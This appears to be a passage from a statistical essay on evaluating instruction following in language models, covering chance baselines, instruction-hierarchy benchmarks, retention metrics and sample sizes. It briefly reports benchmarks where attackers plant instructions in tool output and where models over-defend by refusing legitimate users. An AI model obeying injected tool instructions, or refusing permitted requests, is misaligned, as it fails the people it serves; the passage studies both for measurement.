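A model that ignores the instructions will sometimes put the three ranks in the right order by chance. If its three rankings differ only through random noise of the same kind, and there are no ties, the target's ranks are equally likely to fall in any of six orders. Only one order has the instructed rank best, the original in the middle and the reversed worst, so the model would meet the rank requirements one time in six, or 16.7%.

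The same value follows from the formula for passing a pair of driving instructions. A system that made independent random choices passed a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Here *p* is the chance that a noisy rank is better than the original one. If the original rank is also a random draw, *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is one sixth.

Instructor-XL's 2.7% is far below this, but a model can score that low without working against the instructions. If a model barely distinguishes an instruction from its reverse, the target will rise in both conditions or fall in both. Its original rank will then be the highest or lowest of the three, and the case passes only if that rank is in the middle.

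A simple model shows the effect of this similarity. Suppose the two instructions change the target's position by amounts that each follow a normal distribution around zero and have correlation *ρ*. The chance of the right order is then arccos(*ρ*) / 2π, with the angle in radians.

| Correlation between the two changes | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| −1 | 50% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% |
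| 0.9 | 7.2% |
| 0.95 | 5.1% |
| 0.99 | 2.3% |

Pure noise corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, because both changes start from the same noisy original rank. A pass rate of 2.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.986. This is only a rough guide, because real ranks aren't normally distributed and SICR's score requirements lower the rate further. Still, it shows that a model with no preference between the two instructions could easily have a SICR as low as Instructor-XL's.

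The top row of the table matters for interpreting high scores because a model that always moved the target in opposite directions under the two instructions, but chose the directions at random, would pass half of the cases. A score above 16.7%, such as GPT-4o's 32.1%, is therefore evidence that a model distinguishes the instructions, but it does not quite prove that the model follows each in the right direction. An evaluator can test for this by counting the cases in exactly the wrong order, where the target falls under the instruction and rises under its reverse. If the model is choosing directions at random, the right and wrong orders should be equally common. Subtracting the share of wrong-order cases from the share of right-order cases gives a score whose chance level is zero in every row of the table.

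### The reward formula in WISE

WISE gives partial credit, so it can distinguish a model that moves the target slightly in the wrong direction from one that moves it a long way in that direction. However, its published reward formula has an apparent flaw. When two documents end at the same rank, the one that rose further seems to earn less credit. For example, a document that rose from rank 12 to rank 2 would earn less than one that rose from rank 3 to rank 2, although the instruction affected the first much more.

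The formula could be misprinted, in which case the published scores are sound but readers can't reproduce them from it. If the released code uses the formula as printed, WISE favours models that had ranked the target well before they saw the instruction. Running the code on these two documents and comparing the results would show whether it does. This detail probably doesn't affect the direction of the disagreement over Instructor-XL, because a score of −29.8 has to come mostly from penalties.

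### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Instructor-XL and GPT-4o are now old models, so their scores are weak evidence of how current search systems perform. Later studies cover more models and domains. In *IfIR*, Song, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 retrieval models, including some based on large language models, on searches in expert domains and found that they had significant difficulty with complex, field-specific instructions.

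*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 33 retrieval models on seven datasets, including FollowIR and InstructIR. NV-Embed-v2 had the best results on four of the seven, but GritLM did best on the two datasets with instructions, so the best model for ordinary search is still not the best for search with instructions.

GritLM's lead is weaker evidence of instruction following than it may seem. FollowIR's evaluation includes standard retrieval scores along with p-MRR, and InstructIR's two measures also reward finding the right topic. In the 2024 tests on FollowIR, GritLM-7B had one of the highest standard scores, 24.6, but a p-MRR of almost exactly zero. A model can therefore do well on these datasets overall without changing its rankings much when the instruction changes.

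Velev also left out the newest models by requiring each to have more than 100 citations and publicly available weights. None of the seven datasets includes a reversed condition, so the study can't show whether recent retrieval models still have the weakness that SICR revealed in Instructor-XL.

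## Scores that measure a loss from the baseline

In some evaluations, a model succeeds if it performs at least as well with an added instruction as it did in the baseline condition. For example, a model that solves a problem should still solve it when the user adds a word limit, and a model that obeys a developer's rule should still obey it when a user asks for the opposite.

*Retention* is the share of successes in the baseline condition that remain successes once something is added to the prompt. The ratio of the two average scores can't be lower than retention on the same prompts, and it can be considerably higher, because it also includes new successes. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 prompts in the baseline condition and 72 after a change, so that the ratio is 90%. If 60 of those 72 are prompts it also passed before and 12 are new successes, its retention is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

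### IHEval's three settings

A chat model receives a system message from the developer, requests from the user, and results from tools such as web search. An *instruction hierarchy* ranks these sources in a fixed order, and the model should follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) tests whether models do this, using 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from the user's text, and the user may ask for a Spanish translation instead. A program scores how well the model did the higher-priority task.

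Each task has three settings:

- Reference: one user message contains all the instructions, and they agree.
- Aligned: the instructions come from different sources and still agree.
- Conflict: a lower-priority source contradicts a higher-priority one.

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict | Conflict / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 | 76% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 | 55% |
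| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 | 36% |
| Mistral-Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 | 34% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 | 15% |

GPT-4o lost 1 point when the instructions came from separate sources and another 21 when they conflicted. LLaMA-3.1-70B had the best reference score in the table but lost 13.5 points in the aligned setting, where the instructions come from separate sources but don't conflict. Without that setting, all 78 points it lost would look like a failure to resolve conflicts.

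More than half of LLaMA's early loss comes from one task, in which the instructions are part of the text that a tool retrieves. The model's score on that task fell from 89.0 in the reference setting to 20.3 in the aligned setting, and then to 2.2 under conflict. A score of 2.2 is 2% of the reference score but 11% of the aligned score. The aligned setting is the better baseline for an evaluator who wants to measure only the effect of conflicts.

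### Dividing by the reference score

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide performance under conflict by reference performance and call the result the conflict resistance rate. This is sensible because a model that can't do a task will also fail it under conflict, whatever its priorities. If success under conflict requires both the skill to do the task and the right choice of instruction, and the two are independent, the conflict score is the product of their probabilities. Dividing by the reference score then leaves the probability of the right choice.

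The ratio can also make a model with a poor reference score look better than it is. In one IHEval task, an attacker adds instructions to a tool's output. Mistral-Large scored 69.0 on the reference version and 13.5 under attack, a ratio of 20%. LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 100 and 14.0, a ratio of 14%. Mistral-Large looks clearly better at resisting the attack when judged by the ratio, although its score under attack was slightly lower.

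This correction would be fair if skill and priority were independent, but they may not be. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a conflict misleads any model on 20% of the easy prompts and 60% of the hard ones. A strong model that can do every task scores 100% in the reference setting and 60% under conflict. A weak model that can do only the easy tasks scores 50% and 40%. The weak model's ratio is 80% and the strong model's is 60%, even though conflicts affect both in the same way. The weak model's ratio is higher because it leaves out the hard prompts, where conflicts mislead models most often. Comparing the models only on prompts that both can do would remove this advantage, but selecting prompts by their results introduces another bias, regression to the mean.

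A ratio can also exceed 100%. Some hierarchy tests tell the model to grant access only to users who give the right password. A model that turns everyone away does perfectly against attackers but badly with legitimate users, so it might score 60% in the reference setting and 90% under conflict, a ratio of 150%. Chen and colleagues interpret values above 100% as a sign of over-defence. Averaging can hide this problem, because ratios of 150% and 50% average to 100%, which looks like no loss. Chen and colleagues average 36 ratios in each domain for one of their four benchmarks, which covers six languages.

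Their main result is that training on conflicting text-processing instructions raised the average ratio by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. The ratio would also rise if performance without conflicts fell, so they report that performance separately. Its average over eight benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. If Gemma's score without conflicts had fallen from 80% to 78.9% while its score with conflicts stayed at 60%, its ratio would have risen by only one point. Most of the improvement must therefore come from better performance under conflict.

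### Conflicts between two constraints

IHEval's tasks differ in difficulty, which makes it harder to isolate a model's choice of instruction. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simpler conflicts. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". The system message contained one constraint and the user message the other, and each constraint had priority in half of the prompts.

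With only one constraint in the prompt, the six models complied in 74.8% to 90.8% of responses, depending on the model and prompt style. When constraints conflicted, average compliance with the system message's constraint ranged from 9.6% for Qwen-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

These scores need a second baseline, which is the score of a model that ignores which constraint has priority. For example, a model that always writes in English satisfies the priority constraint in half of the language conflicts. GPT-4o-mini complied with single constraints roughly 85% of the time, so a model with the same compliance that always favoured the same constraint would score about 43%. GPT-4o-mini scored 45.8%, which is barely higher. Dividing that by its single-constraint score gives 54%, but a model on which the system message had no special influence would get about 50%, so the 54% doesn't mean that the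 system message kept half of its influence.

Qwen-7B's 9.6% is far below that level, so the model must usually have followed the user's constraint or satisfied neither. Geng and colleagues separate these cases by recording the shares of responses that satisfy only the priority constraint (*R*₁), only the other constraint (*R*₂), or neither (*R*₃). Their Priority Adherence Ratio, *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂), leaves out the third group.

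Suppose one model's three shares are 10%, 2% and 88%, and another's are 45%, 35% and 20%. The first model's ratio is 83% and the second's is 56%. The first model is better at choosing the right constraint when it satisfies either, but it satisfies the right one far less often. A developer who relies on the system message needs both *R*₁ and the ratio.

### Controls reported separately

These models date from 2024, and current ones do much better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations five times each on 2,688 scenarios. Overall compliance under conflict ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with the system message and 69.6% when a tool's output conflicted with the user's request.

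Of the 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 contain a conflict and 365 are controls. For conflicts with the system message, the control keeps the system's constraint but has a compatible user request. For conflicts with tool output, the control is an ordinary task with clean tool output. McCauley and colleagues report the control scores separately instead of dividing the conflict scores by them. This helps readers spot excessive caution, because a model that refuses every request would pass a test that bans a word but fail the controls that ask for useful work.

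Chen and colleagues divide these conflict scores by the control scores. However, the controls for tool conflicts serve many kinds of conflict, so the two parts of the ratio come from different tests. A result of 80% therefore doesn't mean the model kept 80% of its earlier successes.

Some of the benchmark's conflict scenarios themselves use composite criteria. In the strictest version of the system-message tests, a model has to satisfy the original constraint and also refuse in the words the system message prescribes. A model that protects a secret but declines in its own words fails. Compliance can therefore be lower on this version because of the required wording, even if the model resists the user's request just as well.

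Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, match their controls more closely by replacing only the conflicting content with compatible content. A refusal of the matched prompt is therefore direct evidence of over-caution. Their "reference" set serves a different purpose from IHEval's. It keeps the conflict but removes the markers that identify the source of each instruction, so it measures how much the markers help.

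### Constraints the answer already met

Conflicting instructions can make a task harder by design. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, instead add constraints that should make no difference. Their metric, SustainScore, takes four steps:

1. Give the model a set of tasks without extra constraints and keep those it solves.
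2. Derive five constraints from each correct answer, covering its length, keywords, method, style and structure.
3. Add the constraints to the original prompt and run the model again.
4. Calculate the share of these tasks that the model still solves.

In symbols, if *S* is the set of tasks solved in the first run:

SustainScore = (number of tasks in *S* solved with the constraints) / (number of tasks in *S*)

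SustainScore therefore measures retention directly. It counts only whether the answer to the task is correct, so a response can succeed while breaking the added constraints.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs owned by three people. Its answer had to contain at least 18 full sentences and avoid the word "metal". The model correctly found that the three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

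The study covers 21 models on mathematics, programming, and questions that require several pieces of information. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.3% | 70.6% | 42.8% | 67.9% |
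| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Claude's average was the highest of the 21. Qi and colleagues conclude that following instructions interferes with solving tasks, even when the constraints describe something the model has already done.

A manual check found that 195 of 200 constraints correctly described the original answer. If the errors were independent and equally common in all five types, about 12% of prompts would include at least one constraint that the original answer did not meet.

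A larger problem is that SustainScore never reruns the tasks the model failed at first. Claude initially solved 45.1% of the multi-step questions and retained 85.0% of those successes, so it went from right to wrong on 6.8% of all the questions. If the added constraints also led it to solve about one in eight of the questions it had failed, its overall accuracy would not have changed.

### Regression to the mean

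Some loss is likely even if the constraints have no effect, because a model's first successes include lucky ones that it may not repeat. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases selected for a good result to do less well when measured again.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The model always solves 50 of them and has a 60% chance of solving each of the other 50. The table shows the expected results when an evaluator reruns only the tasks the model solved, at the same difficulty.

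| Type of task | Tasks | Solved at first | Solved again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Solved 60% of the time | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 68 |

Retention is 68 out of 80, or 85%. The apparent loss of 15% comes entirely from the selection. If the evaluator reran all 100 tasks, the model would also solve 12 of the 20 it had failed, and its accuracy would again be 80%.

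The general formula is short. If *p* is the chance of solving a particular task and the two attempts are independent, the chance of solving it both times is *p*². Expected retention is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. With *m* for the average of *p* and *v* for its variance, this becomes:

expected retention = *m* + *v* / *m*

In the example, *m* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.04, which gives an expected retention of 85%. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, expected retention is 100%. If every task has the same chance of success, expected retention equals the model's accuracy. All other cases fall between these two limits.

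The decoding settings do not rule out this explanation. Qi and colleagues ran every evaluation at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next token, so the same prompt should give nearly the same answer each time. But the second prompt is different, and a small change in wording can change the model's answer even if the new prompt is no harder. Here, *p* is the share of equally good versions of the prompt on which the model would succeed. Rerunning the original prompt unchanged would be a weak baseline because retention would be close to 100%.

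The formula also provides a check on the published scores, because expected retention can't be lower than accuracy if the constraints have no effect. On code, Qwen2.5-14B solved 66.2% of tasks at first but retained only 42.8% of its successes, which regression to the mean can't explain. Nine of the 21 models had code SustainScores below their code accuracy, though two were within three points. In mathematics and multi-step questions, every model's SustainScore was higher than its accuracy, so the scores alone don't show that the constraints did any harm.

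The code accuracies should be read with some caution, because five of the six models that the paper calls flagships have exactly the same accuracy, 77.1%. But at least some of the code failures clearly came from the constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to use the word "close" in a function or variable name, and it renamed the function that the task had specified to include the word. Its logic was correct, but a test that called the function by its original name would fail.

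### A longer prompt without constraints

A fair baseline for SustainScore changes the prompt without adding a constraint. Qi and colleagues ran such a control in mathematics, paraphrasing each problem to the same length as the version with constraints. The paraphrase also retests each selected success under new wording.

| Model | Longer paraphrase | With constraints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
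| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 6.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 5.4 points |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 2.9 points |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 4.2 points |

The paraphrase alone removed 6.8% of Qwen2.5-14B's successes, compared with 9.7% for the constraints, although the paper calls the drop from the paraphrase negligible. Across the six models, the average loss was 5.4% for the paraphrase and 10.6% for the constraints, so about half of the loss attributed to constraints also appeared without them. The remaining difference of 5 points is a better estimate of interference. The loss was larger with constraints for all six models, which supports the claim that constraints do some harm in mathematics.

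This estimate could still be slightly too low or too high. An awkward paraphrase might make a problem harder, which would hide part of the interference. The constraints might change the prompt more than a paraphrase does, which would leave some regression to the mean in the difference. Code and multi-step questions, where the losses were larger, have no equivalent control.

Results for single constraints give some indirect evidence about those tasks. The table shows average scores for the 15 smaller models. Its last column is the product of the scores for the five types of constraint, which is the expected score for all five together if each type caused failures independently.

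| Task | One constraint | Five constraints | Five if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89% | 87% | 57% |
| Multi-step questions | 74% | 68% | 22% |
| Code | 80% | 64% | 33% |

In mathematics, the first constraint accounts for most of the loss and the other four add very little. This would be expected if certain tasks are fragile and fail after almost any change to the prompt. Multi-step questions show a similar pattern. In code, the loss grows from 20% to 36%, so additional constraints seem to increase it further.

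Another experiment increased the number of required keywords in mathematics problems from 1 to 16. On average, models included the keywords more than 94% of the time but solved only about 84% of the tasks. Most of the decline came within the first five keywords, and the score was nearly flat after that. Qi and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that five constraints are enough to measure a model's robustness. The plateau could also occur because only a fixed group of tasks is fragile, and running several paraphrases of every problem would show how large that group is.

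### Instructions that change the correct answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asks models to answer multiple-choice questions and do something simple with the answer, such as print its text in capitals, reverse it, or add one if it is a number. The baseline is the same question with an instruction to print only the letter or number of the correct option. *KCIF* scores every question in both conditions, rather than selecting only those the model got right, so lucky successes and unlucky failures should balance out.

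| Model | Baseline score | Average drop | Percentage drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.41 | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.29 | 36.2% |

The smallest model has the smallest drop in points but the largest in percent, because its baseline score is only 0.10. Random guessing would score well above that, since three of the five question sets offer only two answers. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so its percentage drop is weak evidence of how instructions affect its knowledge.

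These drops don't measure interference the way SustainScore is meant to, because reversing a phrase is an extra task, and a model can find the right answer but make a mistake while reversing it. Automatic classification helps separate these mistakes from wrong answers by checking whether the output matches a wrong option or a badly transformed right one, and can classify about 80% of the errors.

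KCIF also includes instructions that should change nothing. If the correct answer is a word, for example, an instruction to add one to any numeric answer doesn't apply, and the model should print the word unchanged. The baseline for these cases is an instruction to print the text of the answer. The largest models, including GPT-4o, still lost 10% to 15% on most such instructions and about 35% on those about reversing text or changing its case. Murthy and colleagues didn't use random sampling either, but this doesn't bias the average because they didn't select cases based on success. These losses are stronger evidence of interference than the SustainScore results for mathematics, but they come from 2024 models, and irrelevant text of the same length might have had a similar effect.

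### Gains and costs from a persona

An instruction can improve one part of a response and damage another. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured both effects for personas, which are instructions to answer in a role such as a cardiologist or data scientist. They took tasks from real chatbot conversations and wrote each one with and without a persona. Both versions had the same constraints, such as a ban on commas, which a program checked. A language model rated other qualities of the responses from 1 to 5.

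| Model | Constraints met, no persona | Constraints met, persona | Change in expert depth | Change in procedural quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |

The share of responses that met all their constraints fell by 17 to 30 points for all eight models in the study. Expert depth and procedural quality (whether a plan or piece of code is complete and usable) rose for most of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse on both.

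The gains in depth and procedural quality remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for longer responses, and judges from other model families also found them. The adjustment barely changed the fall in compliance. Responses with a persona also tended to contain more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, but this difference disappeared after the adjustment. The two versions of each conversation started with the same task but could then receive different follow-up questions from a simulated user, over up to five turns, so later differences don't come from the persona's wording alone.

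The choice of scale affects how the losses compare. Gemini and Qwen both lost about 29 points of compliance, but Gemini's normalised gain is −277% and Qwen's is −187%, because Gemini started closer to the maximum. As a share of the baseline, the later score is 67% for Gemini and 66% for Qwen, which better reflects how similar their losses were. Ji and colleagues also convert changes in the ratings into percentage points by dividing by 5, although a scale from 1 to 5 spans only 4 points. Qwen's gain in depth therefore appears as 19 percentage points instead of 24.

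Reporting the results separately lets users choose according to the task. Someone who wants detailed advice from GPT-5.4 may accept the loss in compliance, while someone whose software needs a fixed format probably won't. On the study's percentage scale, GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 points in depth and 10.2 in procedural quality but lost 20.1 in compliance. The average of the three changes is −0.7, which would make the persona appear to have almost no effect.

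## Sampling noise and the number of prompts needed

Evaluators estimate an uplift or a loss from a limited set of prompts, so other prompts of the same kind, or a second run of the same ones, would give a slightly different result. A difference between two conditions contains the noise of both scores and is often harder to measure than either score. Comparing the two conditions prompt by prompt removes some of this noise, but many published differences are still too small to distinguish from noise with the number of prompts in the benchmark.

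### The margin of error on an uplift

On a benchmark of 300 prompts, the size of IFBench, a model might comply 80% of the time when given the instruction and 75% of the time without it. The standard error of a compliance rate *p* on *n* prompts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. The margins are therefore 4.5 points for the 80% rate and 4.9 points for the 75% rate.

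Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the variance of the difference between two models that answer the same questions. The formula works equally well for one model in two conditions:

variance of the uplift = (Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)) / *n*

*X* is 1 if the response to a prompt complies in the instructed condition and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y* is defined the same way for the baseline condition. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is positive if prompts that get a compliant response in one condition also tend to get one in the other.

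If each condition uses its own prompts, the covariance is zero and the variances add. The variance of the uplift is then (0.16 + 0.1875)/300 and the margin of error is 6.7 points, so a measured uplift of 5 points could actually be a small loss.

If both conditions use the same prompts, the evaluator can count the prompts on which the outcome changed. Suppose the model complies only with the instruction on 10% of prompts and only without it on 5%. It then complies in both conditions on 70% of prompts, and the covariance is 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.10. The margin of error falls to 4.3 points without any additional responses, and the interval for the uplift, from 0.7 to 9.3 points, no longer includes zero.

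If *b* is the share of prompts gained and *d* is the share lost, the variance is (*b* + *d* − (*b* − *d*)²)/*n*. The table shows how much the margin can vary when the two compliance rates stay at 80% and 75%. Its last column gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 5 points at the 5% significance level.

| Prompts gained | Prompts lost | 95% margin with 300 prompts | Prompts needed |
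|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 2.5 points | 150 |
| 10% | 5% | 4.3 points | 460 |
| 20% | 15% | 6.7 points | 1,090 |
| 25% | 20% | 7.6 points | 1,400 |

In the third row, compliance in one condition is unrelated to compliance in the other, so pairing does not change the margin. In the last row, the model tends to fail in one condition on the prompts it passes in the other, so the paired margin is wider than the unpaired one. Evaluators should therefore publish the shares gained and lost along with the two rates.

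In the second row, 300 prompts are enough to make an observed uplift of 5 points significant, but not enough to detect a true uplift of that size reliably. About 38% of experiments would miss it by producing a result that isn't significant.

### Comparing two uplifts

Evaluators often want to know whether one model responds more to an instruction than another. If both uplifts have a margin of 4.3 points and their errors are independent, the gap between them has a margin of 4.3 × √2, or 6.1 points.

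The gap is also likely to be smaller than the uplifts. The number of prompts needed is proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A gap half the size of an uplift has twice the variance and a quarter of the squared difference, so detecting it takes eight times as many prompts. In the example, detecting an uplift of 5 points takes about 460 prompts, and detecting a gap of 2.5 points between two models' uplifts takes about 3,700. Calculating the gap separately for each prompt can reduce this number if the instruction tends to help both models on the same prompts.

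Composite criteria also need more prompts because a model must pass every test. Suppose a rule requires compliance to rise significantly with the instruction and fall significantly with its opposite. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Raising that to 80% requires each test to have a power of about 89%, which takes about 30% more prompts. When the tests share a baseline, the chance of passing both can be even lower, because a baseline that is too high by chance makes the rise look smaller and the fall look larger.

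Breakdowns by type of constraint are noisier than the overall score because each type has only a fraction of the prompts. IFBench has 58 types, so with one constraint per prompt it would have about five prompts for each. An evaluator who tested 58 uplifts at the 5% level would expect about three significant results even if no instruction had any effect.

### Prediction noise and data noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts, since some are harder than others.

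total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Adding prompts reduces both data noise and prediction noise, but averaging several runs of each prompt reduces only prediction noise. Pairing reduces data noise, because two models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions. Wang illustrates the combined effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

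| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 2–4 points |

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise once the results were paired. One comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, used two versions of a model that came from the same starting point. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of the standard error from prediction noise. The balance depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

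Wang also found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. In the 300-prompt example, the standard errors are 2.2 points for the paired difference and 2.3 for the score of 80%. However, Wang's evidence comes from different models answering questions with right and wrong answers. An uplift compares one model's responses to two prompts, and an instruction that changes most responses could leave little correlation between the conditions.

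Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores as its margin of error. This spread leaves out data noise, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change on a different set of similar prompts. It is also a poor estimate of prediction noise. Wang shows that, with 100 questions and five runs, calculating the variance question by question gives an estimate whose own variance is about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate based on the five total scores.

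### More prompts or more runs

Miller combines both kinds of noise in a formula for the number of prompts. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, and with the two conditions in place of two models, it is:

*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K*₁ + *σ*₂²/*K*₂) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest uplift the evaluator wants to detect, *ω*² is the variance of the true uplift across prompts, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the average prediction variances in the two conditions, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of runs per prompt.

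In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further runs would help much less, because they don't reduce the data noise in *ω*².

Extra runs are most useful when an evaluator can't get more prompts. Suppose two thirds of the variance in the 300-prompt example is prediction noise. Running each prompt four times per condition instead of once would reduce the number of prompts needed to detect the uplift from about 460 to 230, but increase the number of responses from about 930 to 1,850. If new prompts cost nothing to write, they are a better use of a fixed number of responses than extra runs.

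*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this trade-off on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions and, once those ran out, on new wordings of the prompt.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the benchmark more precise. Miller considers a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, the variance between questions is 1/12, and sampling one answer to each adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets the same half of the questions right, so the variance between questions is 1/4. A single run is equally noisy at both settings, but extra runs reduce the 1/6 from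 sampling at a temperature of 1 and can't reduce any of the noise at zero.

### Gaps too small for the benchmark

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked whether public leaderboards have enough questions to support their rankings. The diagnostic divides a benchmark's number of questions by the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. If the ratio is below 1, the gap is unresolved. The 300-prompt example has a ratio of 300/460, or about 0.65, so its uplift is unresolved even though it is significant.

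A gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors but counts as resolved only at 2.80. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. One standard test gave a *p*-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but the ratio was only about one half. An exact version of the test gave 0.054, so even whether this gap is significant depends on the choice of test.

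Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between five models on four tasks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard and found 11 unresolved. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. The models are old and small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so these counts don't describe current leaderboards. Better models may be harder to tell apart if their scores are closer together.

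The diagnostic adds no information about a single gap beyond its *p*-value, as Kotawala acknowledges, because one can be calculated from the other. Its advantage is that it gives the answer as a number of questions. It doesn't show that two models are equal, and it relies on the observed gap, which is a noisy estimate.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied a similar check to nine models' published MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons. The check used only overall scores, so it couldn't pair the answers by question. A paired analysis would probably have found fewer non-significant gaps.

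Those benchmarks have thousands of questions, while many tests of instruction following have a few hundred. Khan and Kumar (2026) report in *PolyRoute* that their 322 test messages can't separate top systems that score less than about 4 points apart. Their best systems score around 95%, where sampling noise is smaller than it is near 80%, so a benchmark of the same size would usually be less precise for the models in the 300-prompt example.

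### Prompts that come in groups

The margins so far assume that prompts are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones. ManyIFEval has ten prompts for each of its 216 tasks. If an instruction is unusually easy to follow on one task, it may be easy on all ten prompts, which then provide less information than ten unrelated prompts would.

Clustered standard errors account for this by treating the group as the independent unit. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

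| Benchmark | Questions in a group | Clustered error / ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same question in ten languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 1.10 |

For groups of equal size *m*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between uplifts on prompts in the same group. If the 300 prompts came from 30 tasks with ten prompts each, and *r* were 0.2, the variance would be 2.8 times as large. The paired margin would rise from 4.3 to 7.3 points, and the uplift of 5 points would no longer be significant.

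Pairing doesn't remove this problem. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models were unresolved when the questions were treated as independent, and six when they were grouped by subject. Grouping raised the number of questions needed to resolve the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models from 432 to 13,621, because much of that gap came from particular subjects. With only 14 subjects, the exact figures are uncertain, but the number of unresolved gaps was five or six in 99.9% of resamples.

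### Ranking models by their uplift

Even a benchmark that shows a clear average uplift may be poor at ranking models by it. Psychologists know this problem from tests on people, where the reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between individuals. For two measures with equal variance, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the classical formula for the reliability of their difference:

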